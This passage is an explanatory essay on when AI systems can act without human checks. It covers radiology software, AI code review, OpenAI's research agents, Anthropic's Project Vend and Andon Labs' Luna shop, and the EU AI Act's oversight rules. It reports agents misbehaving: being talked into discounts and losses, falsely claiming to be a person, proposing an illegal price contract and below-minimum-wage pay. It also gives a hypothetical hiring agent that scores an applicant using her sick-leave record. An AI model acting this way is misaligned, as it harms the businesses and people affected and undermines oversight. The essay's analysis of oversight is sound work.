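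Earlier software for radiologists had done well in trials but disappointed in clinics. The FDA approved computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which doctors using the software outperformed doctors without it. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 clinicians were using it for about 74% of the country's mammograms. But researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics and found that clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

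That software's failure shows that a tool can do well in a trial and then fail to help in practice, even when a doctor reads every image, possibly because doctors relied too heavily on its prompts. A second human reader worked better, finding more cancers while slightly reducing the number of women called back for further tests. The software was primitive by today's standards, so its failure doesn't show that current models will disappoint.

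### The FDA's two routes and the limits on IDx-DR

The FDA treats software that helps a doctor differently from software that replaces one. As Mousa describes the two routes, an *assistive* tool requires a licensed physician to read the scan and sign the chart, and its maker only has to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. An *autonomous* tool needs no physician to read the image, but its maker has to show that it will reject any scan that is blurred, comes from an unusual scanner or is outside its competence.

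The FDA asks more of autonomous tools because a hidden defect in one, like the faulty update in the benefits office, could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. A physician who has to sign each chart gives the hospital at least a chance to notice a problem.

IDx-DR is one of the few tools with clearance to work autonomously. It examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its operating domain, the stated conditions under which it may act alone, is narrow:

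- The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.
- The clinic must supply two photographs of the back of the eye, centred on the macula (the area responsible for sharp central vision), with a resolution of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.
- If glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil the image, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye-care professional.

Clinic staff can check a patient's age and medical history before the test begins, but the software has to recognise a bad photograph. It doesn't need to judge every eye correctly if it can tell which photographs it can't judge. Rabanser and colleagues found little progress in this ability among AI agents in one of their two tests. A refusal is also useful only if the clinic has someone to refer the patient to.

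Such a list would be much harder to write for radiology as a whole. IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of photograph, whereas a chest CT can show dozens of conditions, including ones the referring doctor never suspected. Developers must also get new approval when they retrain a model, even if the FDA approved the previous version. Mousa gives this as one reason cleared products lag behind the best available models. Requiring fresh evidence makes sense, but it also delays improvements that would help patients. Malpractice insurers are another obstacle because they are reluctant to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed.

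The FDA's requirements are legal, but they largely call for evidence of performance, so a maker can meet them with a better tool and better tests.

### The hours spent on other work

A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, which Mousa cites, found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks that CheXNet's benchmark did not cover: supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and checking whether doctors had ordered the right scans.

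This figure explains less than it may seem to. If AI took over all image reading and everything else took as long as before, a department could treat the same number of patients with 64% of its current hours, and so with about a third fewer radiologists. That would be a major change for the profession. The share of time spent reading images may also have changed since it was measured, and it is probably higher for radiologists who work remotely and rarely meet patients or colleagues.

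Mousa's other explanation is that people order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper, an example of the Jevons paradox. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Hospitals that went digital laid off no radiologists, according to Mousa. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

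If AI cut the radiologist hours needed per patient to 64% of today's level, the number of patients would have to rise by about 56% to keep every radiologist busy (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56). American imaging grew by about that much in eight years. It might not do so again, because the earlier growth had several causes, including faster scanners. Still, the number of radiologists could stay the same even if AI read every image.

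In that case, though, the radiologists would be talking to surgeons and planning examinations, not overseeing the AI. Rising demand for radiologists refutes the prediction that machines would soon make the profession unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether a person should check the machines' readings.

### Katz's proposal and the replies to it

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. In March 2026, he told a forum that his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready*. He proposed that AI read screening mammograms first and that radiologists look only at the ones it flags as abnormal. He asked fellow hospital chiefs whether there was any reason not to press New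 York state to let AI read images without a radiologist.

Under this plan, a woman whose mammogram the software classed as normal would get her result without anyone having seen the image, while positive results would still need a radiologist. Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, had suggested something similar the year before. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their proposal, in which AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. They argue that radiologists who work with an AI assistant don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves, so a clear division of cases may work better than having both look at everything. Unlike Katz, they want hospitals to test such arrangements in pilot programmes before relying on them, and they think current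 evidence doesn't support complete automation.

Katz's fellow panellist David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, supported him by saying that, for women who aren't at high risk, a negative result from his network's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But most women who go for screening don't have breast cancer, so most negative results would be right even if the software were mediocre. Suppose it clears 10,000 women and 3 of them have cancer. If it correctly flagged 47 other women with cancer, it found 94% of the cancers, but if it flagged only 7, it found 70%. Lubarsky's figure fits both cases, and it doesn't show how many healthy women the software flags. He also said that the AI was "actually better than human beings", but to show this, his network would need the same figures for its radiologists on comparable patients. Doctors would also have to follow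 the women over time, because a missed cancer may not be found until much later.

Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death, though he gave no figures either. Doctors Council (2026), speaking for physicians in Katz's own hospitals, welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' judgement but opposed using it to replace them. Hospital chiefs want to cut costs and radiologists want to keep their work, so the evidence each side offers matters more than how confident it sounds.

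Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, disputed the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference in April, he pointed out that radiologists account for less than 1% of his department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would therefore save less than $92 million a year, before paying for the AI, while the department expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. This is a good argument against expecting AI to fix a hospital's finances, but a weaker one for keeping radiologists on every mammogram, because saving several million dollars is still worthwhile if patients are no worse off.

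Seth argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that if no radiologist reads a scan, the hospital, the referring doctor and the vendor can each dispute who is responsible for a missed tumour, and the patient bears the risk in the meantime. He is a radiologist who also works for Rad AI, a company that makes AI tools for radiologists. He goes too far when he claims that current AI systems are approved only to support clinicians' decisions, at least if he includes tools such as IDx-DR. But he accepts that AI will very probably be able to read scans alone one day, and asks for validation in varied clinical settings, clear regulation and a system of accountability before that happens.

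Katz is partly right that regulation is the obstacle. If New York requires a radiologist to read each mammogram, even perfect software couldn't replace the radiologist until the state changed the rule. But changing the rule wouldn't show that the software works as well in his 11 hospitals as it did in the tests, and nobody at the forum seems to have offered evidence that it does.

If AI read images perfectly, the performance obstacle would disappear and the FDA's demand for evidence would be much easier to meet. Insurers would also have less to fear, although they would need to see a record of good results before they were convinced. The work outside image reading would remain, as would the legal requirement for a radiologist wherever it exists, but only the legal requirement would keep a person involved in deciding what the image shows.

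### Code review under a mandate to double output

Software companies have had more freedom to let AI work alone, and there is a detailed record of what happened at one of them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of this mid-sized company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of *pull requests* merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

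The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI. They estimated that AI use raised output by about 46%, and attributed the rest of the increase to company-wide trends. They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The extra work seems to have been real, since the typical pull request grew larger and a bigger share added features or fixed bugs. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

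Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded mainly by handing review to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
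| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Because the total tripled, even a stable percentage meant far more work. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, but this is also the pattern one would expect from people who are running out of time. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%.

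It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that their measures miss defects nobody has found yet, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. A security hole that a reviewer missed, for example, might stay hidden for years.

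Other data suggest that AI moves work from writing code to checking it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a software vendor, covering over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and bug counts by 9%. In the developer survey reported in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced their code review time. Some participants complained that colleagues saved time by generating code that others had to work hard to understand and correct.

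Law plays almost no part in this case. No regulator appears in He and colleagues' account, and towards the end of the study the company began letting software approve some pull requests automatically. Cost also favoured automation. Spending on one of the company's AI tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which is a lot for software but little next to an engineer's salary. The scarce resource was experienced people's attention. The company was also unusually well suited to adopting AI, because it had no limits on AI spending and a lot of new code. In its older code, adopting AI increased output by only about 12%, which was not statistically significant.

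Even if the AI wrote flawless code, someone would still have to decide what the code should do. A developer might ask for a feature that deletes accounts after a year without a login. The AI could build exactly that, and the company could lose customers who pay every year but log in only when something breaks. Code review also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works. If a company stops reviewing code, after a few years it may have no staff who understand the system well enough to change or supervise it.

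### Interventions in OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's researchers often step in while an agent is working, before there is finished code to review. In its September 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post also reports that over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

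A success rate that includes these tasks therefore overstates what the agents can do alone. But the figure doesn't show what the interventions were. Some may have prevented a failure, such as stopping an agent from deleting a dataset, while others may have only changed the request, such as asking for a different chart. OpenAI writes that agents still need significant human steering, which suggests that many interventions mattered. An AI system classified the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Still, nearly half of the successful tasks needed no intervention, and these were long tasks.

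Researchers were also delegating far more. By mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, and some researchers ran four or more agents at once. Someone directing four agents can't follow each one closely, so even a few interventions per task may take up much of the day.

Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If the agents performed research tasks perfectly, they would no longer need correction, but people would still make those decisions unless OpenAI changed its policy.

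### An agent in charge of a shop

Running a shop takes less expertise than radiology or AI research, but it exposes an agent to customers who may want to cheat it. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let an agent based on its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers on the office messaging system and requested restocking. Anthropic's partner in the experiment, the safety company Andon Labs, supplied the goods and the people who stocked the shelves.

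Claudius did several parts of the job well. Anthropic reports that Claudius quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, began taking advance orders after an employee suggested it, and refused requests for harmful substances. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

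Employees soon discovered they could talk Claudius into almost anything. It handed out discount codes, gave some goods away and sold tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to its 25% employee discount, Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. For a day or so it also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

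The shop did considerably better in the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for checking prices, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. A simple procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them was among the most effective changes. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss, even as it expanded to New York and London.

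A second AI agent, which Anthropic appointed as the shop's chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Another copy of a system may therefore be a poor replacement for a human supervisor.

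It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in the same period, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts. The better results came while a person still had to approve every purchase, since Claudius could not pay for goods itself.

Claudius improved more at ordinary trading than at resisting manipulation. It and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The journalists were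 trying to trick it, so these losses aren't typical of a normal week, but a shop open to the public can't rule out customers who do the same.

Andon Labs has since tried a larger version. In 2026 it took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) explains that the founders want to find out where such agents fail, and don't plan a chain of AI-run shops. After four months Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close.

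In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and assess the worker. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Without the company's prompting, Luna might never have acted on the lateness.

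The same article describes a case in which the people in the shop had too little authority. Two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payments. Completing the order took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

Most of the problems in these shops arose because the agents performed badly, and a perfect agent would have no trouble with discounts, rotas or onion contracts. It would still need people to carry boxes and a company to take on legal commitments. Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Neither those people nor the company would have to check the agent's decisions. The expense might even be a reason not to check them, since a small shop earns too little to pay someone to supervise its manager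 all day.

Dismissals may be an exception. Andon Labs has promised its workers that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, though Fortune (2026) notes that the company added "For now". An AI manager that never made mistakes would remove the practical reason for that promise, but someone might still think that a worker about to lose her job should be able to put her case to a person.

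## What the EU AI Act requires of an autonomous system

For some biometric systems, the EU AI Act requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. It doesn't require this approval for other high-risk systems, but people must be able to watch them and intervene. Many AI agents aren't high-risk. Still, people often describe the Act as forbidding AI systems to act alone. For example, *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) calls a "human in the loop" a crucial part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

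Suppose a software company sells an agent that does most of a recruiter's work. It finds candidates on professional networks, screens CVs, interviews people by chat and sends rejections. A logistics firm uses it to hire warehouse supervisors. In a typical week 1,000 people apply, and the agent rejects 900 and passes the other 100 to a manager. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider and the logistics firm is the deployer.

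### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design, and that its definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system's class depends mainly on the purpose its provider specifies.

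The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the rule from May 2026, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment before sale under the EU product safety laws in Annex I. Software that sets the dose in an insulin pump would normally qualify this way. The second is through Annex III, which covers eight areas of use. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit scoring, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

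The hiring agent falls under Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the employment category includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and the agent does both. Nannini and colleagues also class recruitment agents as high-risk, but they expect agents that write code or answer customers to face mainly transparency duties, unless their work is used in something like a credit decision. By that standard, Claudius could run its shop in the EU without the Act requiring human oversight. Luna probably couldn't, because it assessed an employee for dismissal, and Annex III also covers decisions about people's terms of work.

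A system in one of the eight areas can avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm and only performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, checks past human decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But a system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating things like their abilities or behaviour, is always high-risk. The hiring agent scores applicants on their work history, so it can't use these exceptions. The European Commission's *Employment* lists automated job matching and ranking among the high-risk uses.

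The provider can't avoid the rules by leaving the final choice to a manager. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone doesn't change a system's risk class. It matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) notes that a tool can be high-risk because it materially influences a hiring decision, even if a human makes that decision.

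General-purpose agents are harder to classify. An employer could ask an ordinary office agent to sort a folder of CVs, even if the provider never marketed it for recruitment. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft guidelines treat such an agent as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's other materials show that high-risk use is foreseeable. If the provider has properly excluded recruitment and an employer adapts the agent for it anyway, the employer legally becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties.

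Even specialists often can't tell which class a system belongs to. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. One of their own examples is an agent that analyses leases, which may be ordinary office software until a lawsuit begins, when its work starts to resemble evaluating evidence for a court.

### What the provider has to build

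Article 14 sets out the human oversight requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text after the Act's July 2026 amendment, which left the article's 2024 wording unchanged.

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, with a suitable interface, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The hiring agent would need a screen that shows a recruiter whom it found, what it asked them, and how it judged their answers. If the recruiter receives only a list of 100 names, she can't oversee the other 900 decisions. The Act sets no measurable standard for "effectively", such as the share of wrong rejections that an overseer must catch.

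Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from normal use or foreseeable misuse. For instance, a manager might tell the agent to look for "digital natives", and the agent might then reject most applicants over 50. The overseer therefore needs to see the manager's instructions as well as the agent's output. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so the provider can't use it as a substitute for proper testing.

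Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An agent that rejects job applicants by itself needs closer oversight than one that only suggests interview questions. The provider might build in a 48-hour delay before any rejection goes out and instruct the employer to check a random sample of 50 rejections each week.

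Such a sample is better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 45 of the week's 900 rejections are wrong, the sample has a better than 90% chance of revealing at least one of them. If only nine are wrong, the chance is about 40%. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises a wrong rejection when she sees it.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

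- *Understand and monitor the system.* The recruiter should know, for example, that the provider tested the agent only on CVs in English and German, and she should be able to notice if it suddenly starts rejecting most applicants with Polish CVs.
- *Remain aware of automation bias.* A provider could train recruiters with applications that the agent is known to have misjudged. Awareness of the bias doesn't guarantee that people will resist it, which is a matter for experiments.
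- *Interpret the output correctly.* A score of 62 out of 100 means little by itself. The recruiter needs to see which requirement the applicant failed and which part of the CV or interview led the agent to that view.
- *Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all.* She must be able to put a rejected applicant back in the process, which is useful only while the job is still open.
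- *Intervene or stop the system.* There must be a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

The last point requires more than switching off the model. If the recruiter presses stop and 300 rejections waiting on the mail server still go out, the agent hasn't halted in a safe state. A better design would freeze the outgoing messages, keep every application on file, and tell anyone in the middle of an interview that a person will contact them. The safe state depends on the system, since stopping an insulin pump could injure the patient.

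### The two-person rule for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face with a list of banned fans. Even if the use of the cameras is lawful, the stewards can't turn him away until two qualified people have each checked the match.

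No one may act on the system's identification until these two people have confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to the hiring agent, even if the agent compares an applicant's face with her passport photo to confirm that she is the person taking the interview. Annex III leaves out systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be.

The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match can be especially harmful in these areas, since it may lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. The rest of Article 14 still applies. Article 26 also prohibits police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recorded material.

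### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the deployer's duties. A logistics firm that uses an AI agent in recruitment, for example, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a junior recruiter can see that the agent is misjudging applicants but needs a director's permission to pause it, she lacks authority. If the firm gives her that authority but also gives her other full-time work, she arguably lacks support.

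The firm must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the agent works. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the agent's use. It must keep the agent's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system. Before using such a system in the workplace, it must inform workers' representatives and affected workers.

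Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties weak because, in their reading, the provider must design for oversight and explain the measures, but the deployer has no clear obligation to put them into practice. The Act's text gives some support for a stricter reading. Deployers must take appropriate measures to follow the instructions for use, and Article 26 leaves them free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom would make little sense if they could ignore the measures. If the instructions call for a weekly check of 50 rejections, the firm probably has to carry it out but can choose who does it and on which day.

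### Does the Act ban full autonomy?

Article 14 does not rule out end-to-end autonomy. It requires that people be able to oversee and override the system, and they can do both while the system acts by default. In Baum and Laux's terms, a well-prepared switch can be enough.

Other parts of the Act support this reading. Article 26 refers to high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people, so the legislators expected some systems to make decisions themselves. Article 14(3) requires oversight to suit the system's level of autonomy, which would have little purpose if a person had to approve every decision. The biometric rule also supports this reading, though less strongly. If a person already had to approve every output of every high-risk system, the rule would add only a second person.

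Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), takes a similar view in a guide that isn't legally binding. It says human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, but it insists that a human must be present at some point in the process and that people can't hand over control completely. In one of its examples, a patient injects the wrong dose of insulin because no doctor supervised the system's prescription. This suggests the agency would expect people to review individual outputs where an error can injure someone within minutes.

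Under the Act, a provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk system that nobody can monitor, override or stop, however accurate it is. Better test results may reduce how much oversight is proportionate, but the article on human oversight has no exemption for systems that outperform people. In this respect the legal requirement differs from the argument from reliability, which weakens as error rates fall.

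### Four versions of the hiring agent

Whether the hiring agent would comply depends on its design. This table shows how the Act's text might apply to four possible versions. The assessments are judgements about what is plausible, since no court or regulator has yet applied these duties.

| Version | What the recruiter can do | Would it plausibly comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rejects people at once and shows only its shortlist | She can't see, question or reverse the 900 rejections | No |
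| The recruiter approves every rejection, but sees only a score | She can block any rejection, but has no basis for judging it | Probably not |
| The agent gives reasons, waits 48 hours, and sends each rejection unless the recruiter stops it | She can search and sample the cases, reverse any of them and freeze the whole process | Yes, if she has the training, time and authority |
| The agent rejects only people without a licence the job legally requires, and passes everyone else to the recruiter | She can check the licence rule, correct it and decide the rest herself | Yes, on the same condition |

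The second version is among the weakest, even though it has a human in the loop. Adding an approval button to a bad interface doesn't make a system compliant. If the recruiter has three hours a week for 900 rejections, she can spend 12 seconds on each. The provider would be at fault for not showing her the agent's reasons, and the employer for not giving her enough time.

In the third version, most rejections take effect without anyone looking at them. Article 14 seems to permit this, but Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions about people, may not. A provider could meet the AI Act's design requirements and still sell an agent that an employer can't lawfully use in its default setting.

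The fourth version gives the agent a narrow operating domain, like that of the eye-screening software IDx-DR. This makes it easier to oversee, because the recruiter can check a licence in seconds. But it saves her less work, since she still has to review every applicant who has the licence.

### Dates, fines and missing guidance

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The hiring agent falls under Annex III, so the firm that uses it has no duty of human oversight under the AI Act until December 2027, though other laws may require oversight and it may be prudent anyway.

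The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, and the higher figure applies to most companies. A firm with €2 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €60 million. Compensation for people harmed by a system is separate, and the Product Liability Directive partly covers it.

The EU postponed the duties largely because the technical standards were late. Article 14 is written in general terms, and prEN 18229-1, a standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight, is meant to turn it into specifications that engineers can follow. Companies have a strong reason to wait for it, because a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. In early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft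 that hadn't reached public consultation. The European standards bodies aimed to complete the set of standards by the last quarter of 2026, and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote.

Commission guidance is also late, and it leaves out the hardest part, which is how to comply. Article 6 set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on classification, but the Commission published only a draft in May. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines help a company decide whether its system is high-risk, but they don't explain how to satisfy Article 14, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification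 of High-Risk AI Systems*. They also aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the EU's AI Office specifically on agents in early 2026. In November, McClune still complained that nobody explains exactly how to provide the required human or how authorities will enforce the rule. A company designing a hiring agent now has to rely mainly on the Act's text and on non-binding advice such as AESIA's, which predates the amendment.

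### Can people oversee agents in the way Article 14 assumes?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 depends on a form of control that people can rarely have over agents. Overseers would have to follow an agent's behaviour in real time and be able to halt or reverse it. But agents can act faster than people can follow and may pass work to other agents. People also have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. The company that builds an agent often buys the underlying model from another company, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act requires the model's developer to disclose enough for real oversight.

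These problems could arise with the hiring agent. If it interviews 60 people at once, a recruiter can't read all the conversations as they happen. She can reverse a rejection later, but once the firm has signed a contract with someone else, doing so won't give the applicant the job. Close supervision would also take up much of the time the firm bought the agent to save.

Part of the objection depends on reading Article 14 strictly, but the article doesn't explicitly require anyone to understand every action as it happens. The five abilities apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A delay before rejections go out also gives the recruiter time to look at them. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that kill switches require someone to specify the triggering events in advance. That is true of an automatic cut-off, but a recruiter can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw,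 although noticing that reason is the harder problem.

Requiring more approvals wouldn't solve this problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a sequence of actions can break a rule even if each action looks harmless. Suppose the hiring agent reads an internal applicant's sick-leave record while looking up her job title, and then gives her a low score for "availability". It may have had permission both to open the staff database and to score applicants. A recruiter who approves the rejection sees neither the record nor its connection to the score. The paper recommends software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against what the agent has already done, and calls in a person only in selected cases.

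Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer the wider objection in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* by moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. They agree that supervising an agent action by action would defeat the purpose of using one. Instead, the person responsible writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should take into account, and when it must hand over to a person. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

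The main example is an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The hiring agent could do the same to people returning from parental leave, by rejecting each of them for a lack of recent experience. A recruiter checking one case at a time might agree with every rejection. An agenda could require the agent not to count parental leave as a gap, and to hand over to a person if it rejects an unusually large share of applicants with career breaks.

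Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14. The overseer can monitor the agent if she can compare its behaviour with the agenda, and she can interpret what it does if the agenda states reasons. She can override and stop the agent if she can also change the agenda and safeguards can interrupt the agent. They don't connect any part of their approach to the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. This is a gap, because people who inspect an agent's work afterwards can also trust it too much.

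The reply shows that limits set in advance can be part of the oversight that the Act requires, but they can't be all of it, because Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system "in any particular situation", including situations that the agenda doesn't cover. A hiring agent with an excellent agenda but no stop button would fail this requirement. Baum and colleagues accept that advance limits aren't enough, and present them as a complement to intervention during the work.

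The two sides also agree about today's agents more than they first appear to. Baum and colleagues think that deployed agents don't yet meet their conditions in any demanding sense, since agents don't reliably follow the limits people give them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently satisfy the Act. The two sides disagree about the remedy. Gardhouse and colleagues want lawmakers to change course, while Baum and colleagues would postpone high-risk uses of agents that can't be overseen effectively. Which is better depends partly on what people lose by waiting. A firm can still hire supervisors without using an agent to do it, so it loses little by waiting, but delaying a medical system that would save lives could do much more harm.

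Neither paper settles what a court would accept as effective oversight, including how often a recruiter must inspect the agent's work, how many cases she must read, and what share of its errors she must catch. Baum and colleagues also leave open whether writing a detailed agenda modifies the system enough to give an employer the legal duties of a provider. If it did, careful employers would face heavier obligations than those that left the agent on its default settings.

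Their account of responsibility covers only a single person supervising agents in a defined setting. At the logistics firm, the personnel department might write the agenda, a manager might add the job requirements, and a recruiter might read the logs. If the agent then rejects everyone returning from parental leave, the department, the manager and the recruiter could each reasonably say that someone else was responsible for preventing it.

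## Decisions that the law keeps for a person

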